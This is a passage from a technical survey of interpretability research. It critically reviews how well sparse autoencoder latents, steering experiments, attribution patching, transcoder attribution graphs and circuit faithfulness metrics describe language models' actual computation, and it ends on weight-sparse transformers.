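| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |

Each increase in sparsity worsened the reconstruction but improved the directions. An average input to this model contains only 1.6 features, so an SAE with 13 active latents can spread each feature over several of them. Sparsity helped here because it brought the SAE closer to the actual sparsity of the data. For a real language model, nobody knows the right number of active latents.

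A larger k can also make latents less reliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether latents that were active on a text stayed active when the text was paraphrased. Common latents mostly did. For rare latents, active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, the probability of staying active fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128, while reconstruction improved. Changing the dictionary size made little difference.

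Latents drop out because they compete for a limited number of places. With a larger k, the scores around the cut-off are closer together, so a small change in wording can push a latent out. Latents nearest the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Some rare latents may respond to particular words, so they should stop firing when those words change. But a label that describes a topic would still mislead a reader about when such a latent fires.

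### Autoencoders with random parts

Real models come without a list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different comparison there. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, two open language models, alongside three versions that could learn less:

- The frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
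- The frozen encoder keeps the encoder's weights random, and learns the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active.

All versions used the same data and settings, with 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. If a quality score measures whether an SAE has found meaningful features, the fully trained SAE should score much higher than the other versions.

The researchers used three scores besides explained variance. To measure interpretability, they had a language model read up to 15 texts on which a latent was most active and write a short description. Another copy of the model used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, and guessing gives 0.5 because half the texts activated the latent. Sparse probing measured how well the best single latent predicted a property such as sentiment.

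The researchers tested causal editing with RAVEL. After training a mask to choose which latent values to copy, they might copy those values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

The best baselines scored close to trained SAEs on all three measures, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The table gives averages over three training runs of BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 active latents.

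| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder scored the 0.69 for probing but did badly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored the 0.73 for editing but did worse at probing. Over both models and all the layers tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Its advantage on the downstream tests is usually small.

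The editing scores from the other two layers provide little evidence either way. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at changing the target fact and succeed completely at leaving other facts alone. Every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on layer 19 of Gemma, and between 0.48 and 0.54 on Llama. The trained and frozen SAEs score similarly there because none of them edits well. Even on layer 12, the frozen decoder's score of 0.554 is not far above 0.5.

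### What the partly frozen autoencoders could still learn

None of the three baselines is fully random. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. In two of the baselines the encoder trains freely, so a latent with a random direction may still have learned to fire on a real pattern in the text. The frozen encoder is the fairest control for these two scores, and it did worst on single-latent probing. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, although those that did had sensible descriptions, such as words for kindness and other positive traits. The frozen decoder is not fully random either, because the researchers drew its random directions to match the overall spread of the model's activations, which raised its explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570.

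The soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal more than its name suggests. A direction v that stays at a cosine of 0.8 with its start w can have the form

$$v=0.8\,w+0.6\,u$$

where u is any direction perpendicular to w. Gemma's layers have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large nearly every feature is close to perpendicular to a random direction. The latent can therefore tilt towards almost any feature until their cosine is about 0.6, whereas two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Several latents could do better together. If ten of them tilted towards the same feature and fired equally, their random parts would largely cancel, and the sum would have a cosine of about 0.92 with the feature.

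Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of a given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. This rules out a close match by a single latent, but not partial matches or matches by groups of latents. Their stricter versions are more convincing because raising the limit to 0.95 reduces how far a latent can tilt towards a feature from 0.6 to about 0.31, yet causal editing scores fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and probing scores from 0.659 to 0.637.

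They chose the soft-frozen design because ordinary training seemed to behave similarly. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, though most of its directions had barely moved. The researchers hypothesize that an SAE may get much of its reconstruction from choosing well among nearly random directions.

The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the scores than about SAEs. If an SAE with random directions can get 0.69 on probing, a trained SAE's 0.72 is poor evidence that its directions are right. But two SAEs can get similar scores for different reasons, so the result does not show that trained latents are random or meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and recommend reporting each score as a gap over frozen baselines. The SAEBench audit's probing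 results are compatible with this critique, since scrambling a decoder left the probing score unchanged.

### Steering a model with latents

Steering is a more direct test of what a latent does. The researcher adds the latent's direction to the model's activations while it writes, and checks whether the text moves towards the latent's label:

$$x_{\text{steer}}=x+\alpha\,m\,v$$

Here v is the latent's direction, m is typically its highest activation on ordinary text, and α sets the strength.

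Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on 500 concepts in each of four layers of two Gemma models. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept C, followed the instruction I and was fluent F. The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept therefore scores nothing.

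| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detecting the concept (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a light form of finetuning | 0.615 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means steers with the same mean difference that sparse probes use to rank neurons, but calculates it for the whole layer at once. It beat the SAEs at both tasks. In the last two rows, which matter most for faithfulness, latents chosen with labelled examples were far better at detecting the concept but no better at producing it, so a latent can be an accurate sign of a concept without being a good way to control it.

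Wu and colleagues warn that the labels are partly to blame, because the automatic system that wrote them tended to describe particular words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* by replacing the labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and matched latents to the tags they best predicted. After removing latents whose direction seemed to have little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches.

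On several of the sites, these latents steered about as well as the LoRA score from AxBench, but usually less well than prompting. The title also claims that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but the comparison is not like for like. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on their own concepts. Theirs were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. AxBench sampled concepts from the SAEs' published labels, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matched pairs. Both results can be true if an SAE has some latents that steer well and many that do not.

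Two of the reply's checks support the latents themselves. Steering hardly got worse when Jørgensen and Hansen skipped the filter for effects on the output, so latents chosen only for predicting a tag often pushed the model towards that topic. When they went back to the original automatic labels, the latents their method had selected still steered better than randomly chosen ones. They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for every latent, but according to its own paper, AxBench chose the strength separately for each concept. A difference in how the two teams tuned strength is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

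### Whether readable latents steer better

If interpretability scores measured faithfulness, SAEs with more interpretable latents should also be better for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by having a language model predict when latents fire, and they scored steering with the AxBench method.

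Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a correlation of 0.54 at about 50 active latents and −0.22 at about 520. Each group had only 15 SAEs, though, and the negative value could easily be chance. This is some of the better evidence that readability and causal effect go together when an SAE is very sparse. But Jørgensen and Hansen found that the sparsity of the SAE made little difference to steering.

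Wang and colleagues then looked for latents that steer well. They amplified one latent at a time and measured the change in the model's confidence in its most likely next token. If the measure is the negative logarithm of that token's probability, a fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.25 raises it by about 0.69. They ranked latents by the size of the change, tested several groups and kept the group that steered best for each SAE. Average steering scores roughly doubled, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, though part of such a gain comes from choosing the best group after seeing the results. Among these latents, the correlation between steering score and interpretability was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

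The two scores measure different parts of an SAE. A description can correctly predict when the encoder activates a latent, while steering depends on how the latent's decoder direction affects the rest of the model. Training optimizes the encoder and decoder together to reconstruct activations, and does not require a latent's direction to have the effect its description implies.

A description can also be wrong about when a latent fires. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined latents that seemed to represent reasoning because they were more active on reasoning texts than on ordinary ones. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of these latents became active when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. For the rest, a language model wrote counterexamples, which were either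 texts without reasoning that activated the latent or paraphrases of reasoning that did not. Steering with the latents hardly changed the models' benchmark results.

The study also includes a simplified mathematical argument for why sparsity might encourage this. Reasoning varies greatly between texts, while the phrases that accompany it are stable and simple. A sparse code can capture these phrases with few active features and drop the rest. If so, sparsity would sometimes select the features that are easiest to label, even when they are only by-products of the behaviour a researcher cares about.

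### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Bal looked for a more extreme failure in the artificial model, what Bal calls causally inert latents. The direction of such a latent matches a true feature almost perfectly, but the latent does not activate when the feature is present, so ablating it has no effect.

Bal reports that up to 77% of recovered features were inert in a poor SAE with 13 active latents, but the paper's details don't show that these features were all recovered. The 77% comes from pairing each of the 22 well-represented features with its closest latent, because 17 of the 22 latents never fired. Bal names only one of the 17 as having passed the cosine limit of 0.90 for recovery, and SAEs with this setting recovered just 11% of features on average. In a later run with stricter control of the software, 18 features passed the limit in the poor SAE, and 3 of them were inert.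 In the better SAE, with 4 active latents, 2 of 22 were inert.

The inert latents in the second run arose because the model had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned one latent for each line. An encoder outputs only positive values, so the latent fired for one member of the pair and never for the other. Bal's matching rule ignored the sign of the cosine, so it counted the latent as a match for both. A rule that required a positive cosine would have rejected these five matches.

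These latents could still steer the model. Setting one of them to a negative value, which its encoder never produces, raised the output for the silent feature 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. Someone who wants to control a model therefore has to test the direction itself, since an ablation with no effect doesn't show that the direction is useless. Successful steering also doesn't show that the latent fires when the feature is present, which has to be tested separately before using the latent for monitoring.

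The counts come from one training run of each SAE on a tiny artificial model, so the rates may not carry over to real models. Bal also checked a published SAE for GPT-2 against 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from a few example sentences and lowering the minimum cosine similarity for a match to 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matching latents never fired. One latent was the closest to eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It may respond to something they share, or the estimated directions may be poor.

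### How strong the intervention is

Comparisons between interventions also depend on how researchers equalise their strength. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, using a single dictionary and two sets of values for its latents. One set came from the SAE's own encoder, and the other came from re-solving for values that reconstruct the activation at least as well, using only the latents that were already active. A good reconstruction therefore does not determine the values, even when the directions stay the same.

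The researchers took pairs of sentences that call for "is" and "are". They copied the difference in a small group of latents from one sentence into the other, and recorded whether the model switched to the other verb. With the encoder's values, a Llama model switched on 175 of 304 new inputs. With the recalculated values scaled so that the total change to the activations was the same size, the model no longer switched on 11 of those inputs, but did switch on one other. When the researchers instead scaled the change to shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount, every result matched the encoder's.

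Neither control is always better. In a small test with "himself" and "herself", matching the size of the change separately at each position in the sentence gave the closest agreement. Matching the effect on the probabilities requires looking at the outputs under study. Zhang and colleagues therefore use it to diagnose disagreements and do not treat agreement with the encoder as proof of faithfulness.

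They did not compare SAEs with other methods, so their result does not overturn AxBench or the reply to it. But both of those studies tuned the steering strength for the best overall rating, so they compared methods at their most useful and let the size of the intervention differ. A steering comparison between trained and frozen latents could give different results depending on whether the researchers equalised the size of the change, its effect on the output, or neither.

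## Language-model circuits built from a few high-attribution units

Steering tests what one latent does. To explain a whole behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, usually by scoring every unit in the model by attribution and keeping the highest-scoring ones. These circuits can be small and still reproduce the behaviour when the other units are ablated. Whether such a circuit describes the model's own computation depends on the choice of units and the ablation used to test it. For one popular kind of unit, the sparsity penalty can favour a wrong description.

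### Estimating the effect of a patch

A language model's layers contain attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and MLP blocks, whose neurons process each token separately. Each head and block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components take as input.

Activation patching measures how much a unit contributes to the difference between two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let the metric m be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, replaces one unit's activation a with its value on the second, and records the indirect effect:

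$$\mathrm{IE}=m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\mid a=a_{\text{patch}}\big)-m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

A large effect means the unit carries information about whether the subject is plural. Measuring each unit's effect takes a separate run of the model, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of units grows. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in a model with 70 billion parameters.

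Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}=\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=a_{\text{clean}}}\big(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

If the replacement value is zero, this is activation times gradient with the sign reversed. It therefore has the same weakness when the change is large.

Suppose the metric is how strongly a head attends to one token, which equals 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a score s. The score is 6 on the first prompt and −2 on the second, so patching the second score into the first prompt lowers the attention from 0.998 to 0.119.

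| Method | Fall in attention |
|---|---|
| Activation patching (the true effect) | 0.88 |
| Attribution patching | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients with ten points | 0.91 |

At a score of 6 the curve is almost flat, so attribution patching misses nearly all of the effect, and a short list of top units would omit this unit. Integrated gradients average the gradient at points between the two scores, including the steep part of the curve. Kramár and colleagues address the problem with less compute by recalculating the attention exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model.

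Kramár and colleagues also found that estimates can fail when a unit's effects nearly cancel. If a unit raises the metric by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1. Overestimating the reduction by 10% gives an estimate of 0.01. They therefore use the estimates to decide which units to patch first. Real patching then removes units whose estimates were too high, but it can't recover an important unit ranked too low to be patched.

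### Circuits made of autoencoder latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues applied these estimates to SAE latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and looked for the latents that make it produce a singular or plural verb. They kept every latent whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold.

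To score a circuit C, they mean-ablated everything outside it and compared the average metric with that of the full model M and that of a model with every unit ablated (∅):

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

If the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit 4, this faithfulness score is 0.75. The completeness score, which is unrelated to the completeness of attributions, applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit, so the ideal is 0. The faithfulness score tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and the completeness score tests whether it is necessary. A circuit can do well on both and still be a wrong account of how its units interact.

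Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Ablating a few of the nodes eliminated the performance.

But some of those nodes were the SAEs' reconstruction errors, which Marks and colleagues allowed in the circuit alongside the latents. These errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Including them makes the decomposition exact, but each error node is a whole vector that nobody can interpret. Deleting the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, while deleting the others did less harm. The count of 100 therefore overstates how well the latents alone explain the model's behavior, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge.

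The circuit they studied by hand was also far from sufficient, with a faithfulness score of 0.21. Its 86 nodes appeared to show the model detecting the subject's number and carrying it past a clause such as "that the managers like". The team had raised the threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable, which made the circuit readable but lost most of the behaviour.

### Whether neurons do as well

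The 1,500 "neurons" in that comparison, as in earlier studies, were entries in the outputs of MLP blocks. An MLP block produces its output by mixing its neurons' activations with a matrix. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead used the activations before this mixing. This made circuits about 100 times smaller on the same verb tasks, now with Llama 3.1 8B. The likely reason is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages neurons to take on distinct roles.

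Latents still had a small advantage until the team replaced integrated gradients with RelP. RelP freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values on the prompt, so that the rest is linear, and multiplies the gradient by the change in activation. For example, Llama's neurons use the function x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = −2, the output is −0.24. Activation times the ordinary gradient gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. With σ(x) frozen at 0.12, the product is −0.24, the amount that setting x to zero would remove.

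About 200 neurons chosen with RelP gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness scores, roughly matching latents from SAEs trained on MLP outputs. The team ranked the neurons on one set of sentences and tested them on another by mean-ablating units in the original model. Unlike SAE latents, neurons don't require a second network or introduce reconstruction error. This weakens the case for using SAEs as a basis for circuits, at least on simple grammar tasks.

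A list of neurons does not show how they connect, so the team also tested connections. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections, too many to read, to exceed a faithfulness score of 0.8.

Their case study used a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, consistent with its label. Rescaling one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

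These experiments test the labels directly, but the researchers chose the factor for each group from a range of −4 to 4, so the results show what a group can do under strong intervention. The labels also simplify what the groups contain. For example, one neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'".

A circuit for one prompt may not describe the task in general. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models, keeping the top 10% of units. They measured how much of each example's circuit consisted of units that recurred in at least half the examples. They also compared how much performance on a task fell when they ablated its own circuit and when they ablated another task's.

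| Units | Share of a circuit that recurs | Extra harm from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were stable but much the same for every task, while neuron circuits were specific to a task but changed from example to example. SAE latents, tested on only one model, behaved much like neurons. The verb sentences in the earlier studies follow fixed templates, which may be why one list of 200 neurons worked for all of them.

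The selection method mattered too. For the same task, RelP and a version of integrated gradients produced circuits of heads and blocks that shared only 23% of their combined members, whereas the circuits that the integrated-gradients method produced for two different tasks shared 56%.

### Attribution graphs

Transcoders make the connections between units easier to trace. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes it, imitates what an MLP block does, predicting the block's output from its input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work at Anthropic and use a cross-layer version. Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

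$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

Here x is the residual stream, a holds the latents and ŷ is the predicted MLP output. Replacing the output of every MLP block with these predictions gives a replacement model. The replacement model built with the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

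To study one prompt, the researchers add the missing error back at every layer and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but only by construction, as with the frozen pathways in image classifiers. Every latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, each equal to the source node's activation times a fixed weight. The researchers draw these contributions in an attribution graph, as arrows from the prompt's tokens, through the latents and error nodes, to the output.

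The full graphs are too large to read, so an algorithm prunes them to the most influential nodes. In these graphs, completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from named nodes instead of errors or pruned nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues tested it on the original. When they ablated latents in the original model, a graph's estimates of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also compared how changes spread through the two models. One layer after a change, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers.

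The graphs omit some parts of the computation by design. They include only active latents, so they miss cases in which the model's answer depends on a latent being inactive. They also freeze attention, so they don't show why a head attended to a particular token. For example, if a sentence mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

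### How a sparse transcoder can skip a step

Ameisen and colleagues count short paths as an advantage because they leave fewer links to interpret. Paths from the prompt to the output averaged 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with transcoders trained for each layer. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, shows that paths can be short because the transcoder has left out real steps.

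A longer write-up of the work, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, describes a network that the researchers built by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The inputs are 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

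The second layer has one, which combines them:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

| a | b | c | d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network therefore works in two steps, and the second uses only the results of the first. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure it never activated a second-layer latent. Its first-layer latents formed a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer preserved the two steps.

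A simplified lookup latent is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which equals 1 on the table's first row and 0 on the other 15 inputs. Four such latents, one for each way the expression can be true, add up to i on all 16 inputs. But they give wrong predictions about interventions. On the first row, setting e to zero in the real network changes i from 1 to 0, because the second layer now receives only g. The lookup latents depend only on a, b, c and d, so they predict that i stays at 1. They can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. If a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the real network gives i = 1 and the lookup latents give 0.

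The sparsity penalty encourages this because it penalizes active latents but adds very little when an active latent writes to more layers. The penalty depends on the combined length of everything a latent writes. Writing with equal strength to four layers instead of one makes that length √4 = 2 times as great, whereas four separate latents would incur four times the penalty of one. On the table's first row, a single lookup latent can replace three active neurons (e, g and i). On inputs that make the expression false, however, the trained transcoder used two or three latents where at most one neuron is active. The toy model is therefore better evidence that the shortcut is possible than that sparsity requires it.

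*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows more cleanly how sparsity causes unfaithfulness, using an ordinary one-layer transcoder. The original network computes the absolute value of each entry in its input separately. When the training data repeated one input with three nonzero entries, the transcoder learned a special latent for it, although the network processes that input like any other. Using one active latent instead of three incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. Such latents formed only when the data contained repetition and the training penalised active latents. Penalising differences between the transcoder's gradients and the network's removed the special latent.

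The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, whereas per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of how the model predicts the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph included general latents for lists of present-tense verbs, while the cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation.

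Steering the verb latents changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, so the model can respond to those directions in general text. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer account might be right in this case. Olah's example also means that agreement with a per-layer transcoder is not proof. Breaking the link between two layers in the original model is a more direct check. If the behaviour persists, the two layers may only have been reinforcing the same feature, in which case skipping one does little harm.

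### Scores that depend on the ablation

Even when the units are fixed, a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original study reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

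That study mean-ablated whole heads outside the circuit at particular token positions. Ablating individual connections instead raised the median score well above 100%. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every position. The score also depended on how it was averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average preference by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%, while averaging the two percentages (75% and 200%) gives 138%. Scores for individual prompts varied so widely that a good average could hide many failures.

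Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues use a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary when its value is replaced with the value from another input, because the position information stays intact, but it seems essential under zero ablation, which destroys that information. Similarly, in the sentence about John and Mary, zero ablation tests for everything needed to produce a name, while mean ablation tests mainly for what selects the right one. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is optimal only relative to a stated ablation.

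More recent work suggests that the problem remains, although some comparisons still hold despite it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task. Keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, as many studies do, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search had selected. In the GPT-2 case, by contrast, testing individual connections had raised the score, so a fixed adjustment can't correct for the choice.

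*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem with zero ablation. In a Llama model, keeping only the heads with near-zero attributions often preserved accuracy better than keeping only the supposed circuit. The problem showed up in a necessity test, where removing those heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. Li and Subramani, however, reached the same conclusions about heads and neurons when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. Large differences between kinds of circuit may therefore be more trustworthy than any single circuit's score.

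Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that very different circuits could do the same task. Circuits extracted with rare words had different connections from those extracted with common words, but each worked on the other's inputs. Repeated searches with similar words also gave different circuits. When the team trained small models to use two different rules, the same tests detected the difference. So a connection's absence from a circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

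### Computations spread over many units

The long-tailed sum suggests an objection to all these methods. If a model uses most of its heads and many of its neurons a little on every prompt, no small circuit is faithful, and a search that returns none is correct. A small circuit that scores well may even be misleading, because mean ablation keeps the part of the removed units' output that is constant across the prompts.

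Superposition provides a partial answer. It works only when few features are present at once, so a model that relies on it should be sparse in the right units. But in Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 of the 10 million latents were active per token. That comes to about 1,800 for a 20-token prompt, which is still too many to read.

Another reply is that people can use a partial circuit to correctly predict the effect of changing its units, even without a complete account of the model. Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier meant to identify people's professions, trained on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person read descriptions of the latents in its circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%,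 while the share of its answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

Such a prediction can be useful even if it is much narrower than a claim to have found the mechanism. For example, the one-unit explanation of the long-tailed sum was wrong about the other thousand units, even though it was right about its own.

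## Circuits in transformers trained with sparse weights

Ordinary training may spread a behaviour over so many units that no short list of them can describe it. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers with most of their weights at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Some circuits in these models are small enough to draw in full, and the researchers used one to correctly predict mistakes the model makes on unfamiliar inputs. But a replication in February 2026 showed that this kind of search for circuits can also find small, readable ones that the model does not use.

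### Learning with few connections

The models are fairly standard transformers, most with eight layers, trained to predict Python code. After each training step, the software keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share of weights it keeps starts at 100% and falls steadily until about halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Training continues to update the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if its weight becomes one of the largest in its matrix. Ordinary pruning followed by finetuning doesn't allow this.

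A neuron with few connections cannot easily read a concept spread over hundreds of channels, so sparse weights favor keeping each concept in one place. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes the goal of making each feature active only occasionally, as a sparse autoencoder does, from the goal of giving features few connections to one another. Zeroing most weights guarantees few connections between features if the model's own neurons and channels are the features.

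Gao and colleagues estimate that a model with sparse weights needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as a dense model of the same ability. One reason is that graphics chips multiply matrices in solid blocks and gain little from scattered zeros. When the team zeroed more weights in a model of fixed size, its circuits became smaller but it predicted code less well. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted code better. The team found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists this as a challenge.

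### Finding a circuit with a learned mask

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them in different ways.

A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a block reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, the search learns a mask much as Zhang's did for image classifiers. It gives every node a number τᵢ and, unless the number is positive, replaces the node's activation xᵢ with its average μᵢ over the training text:

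$$x_i\;\to\;H(\tau_i)\,x_i+\big(1-H(\tau_i)\big)\mu_i,\qquad \min_{\tau}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_i H(\tau_i)$$

H is a step function, equal to 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The objective is the task error plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. Because H is flat on both sides of its jump, its gradient can't be used to update τ, so the search uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

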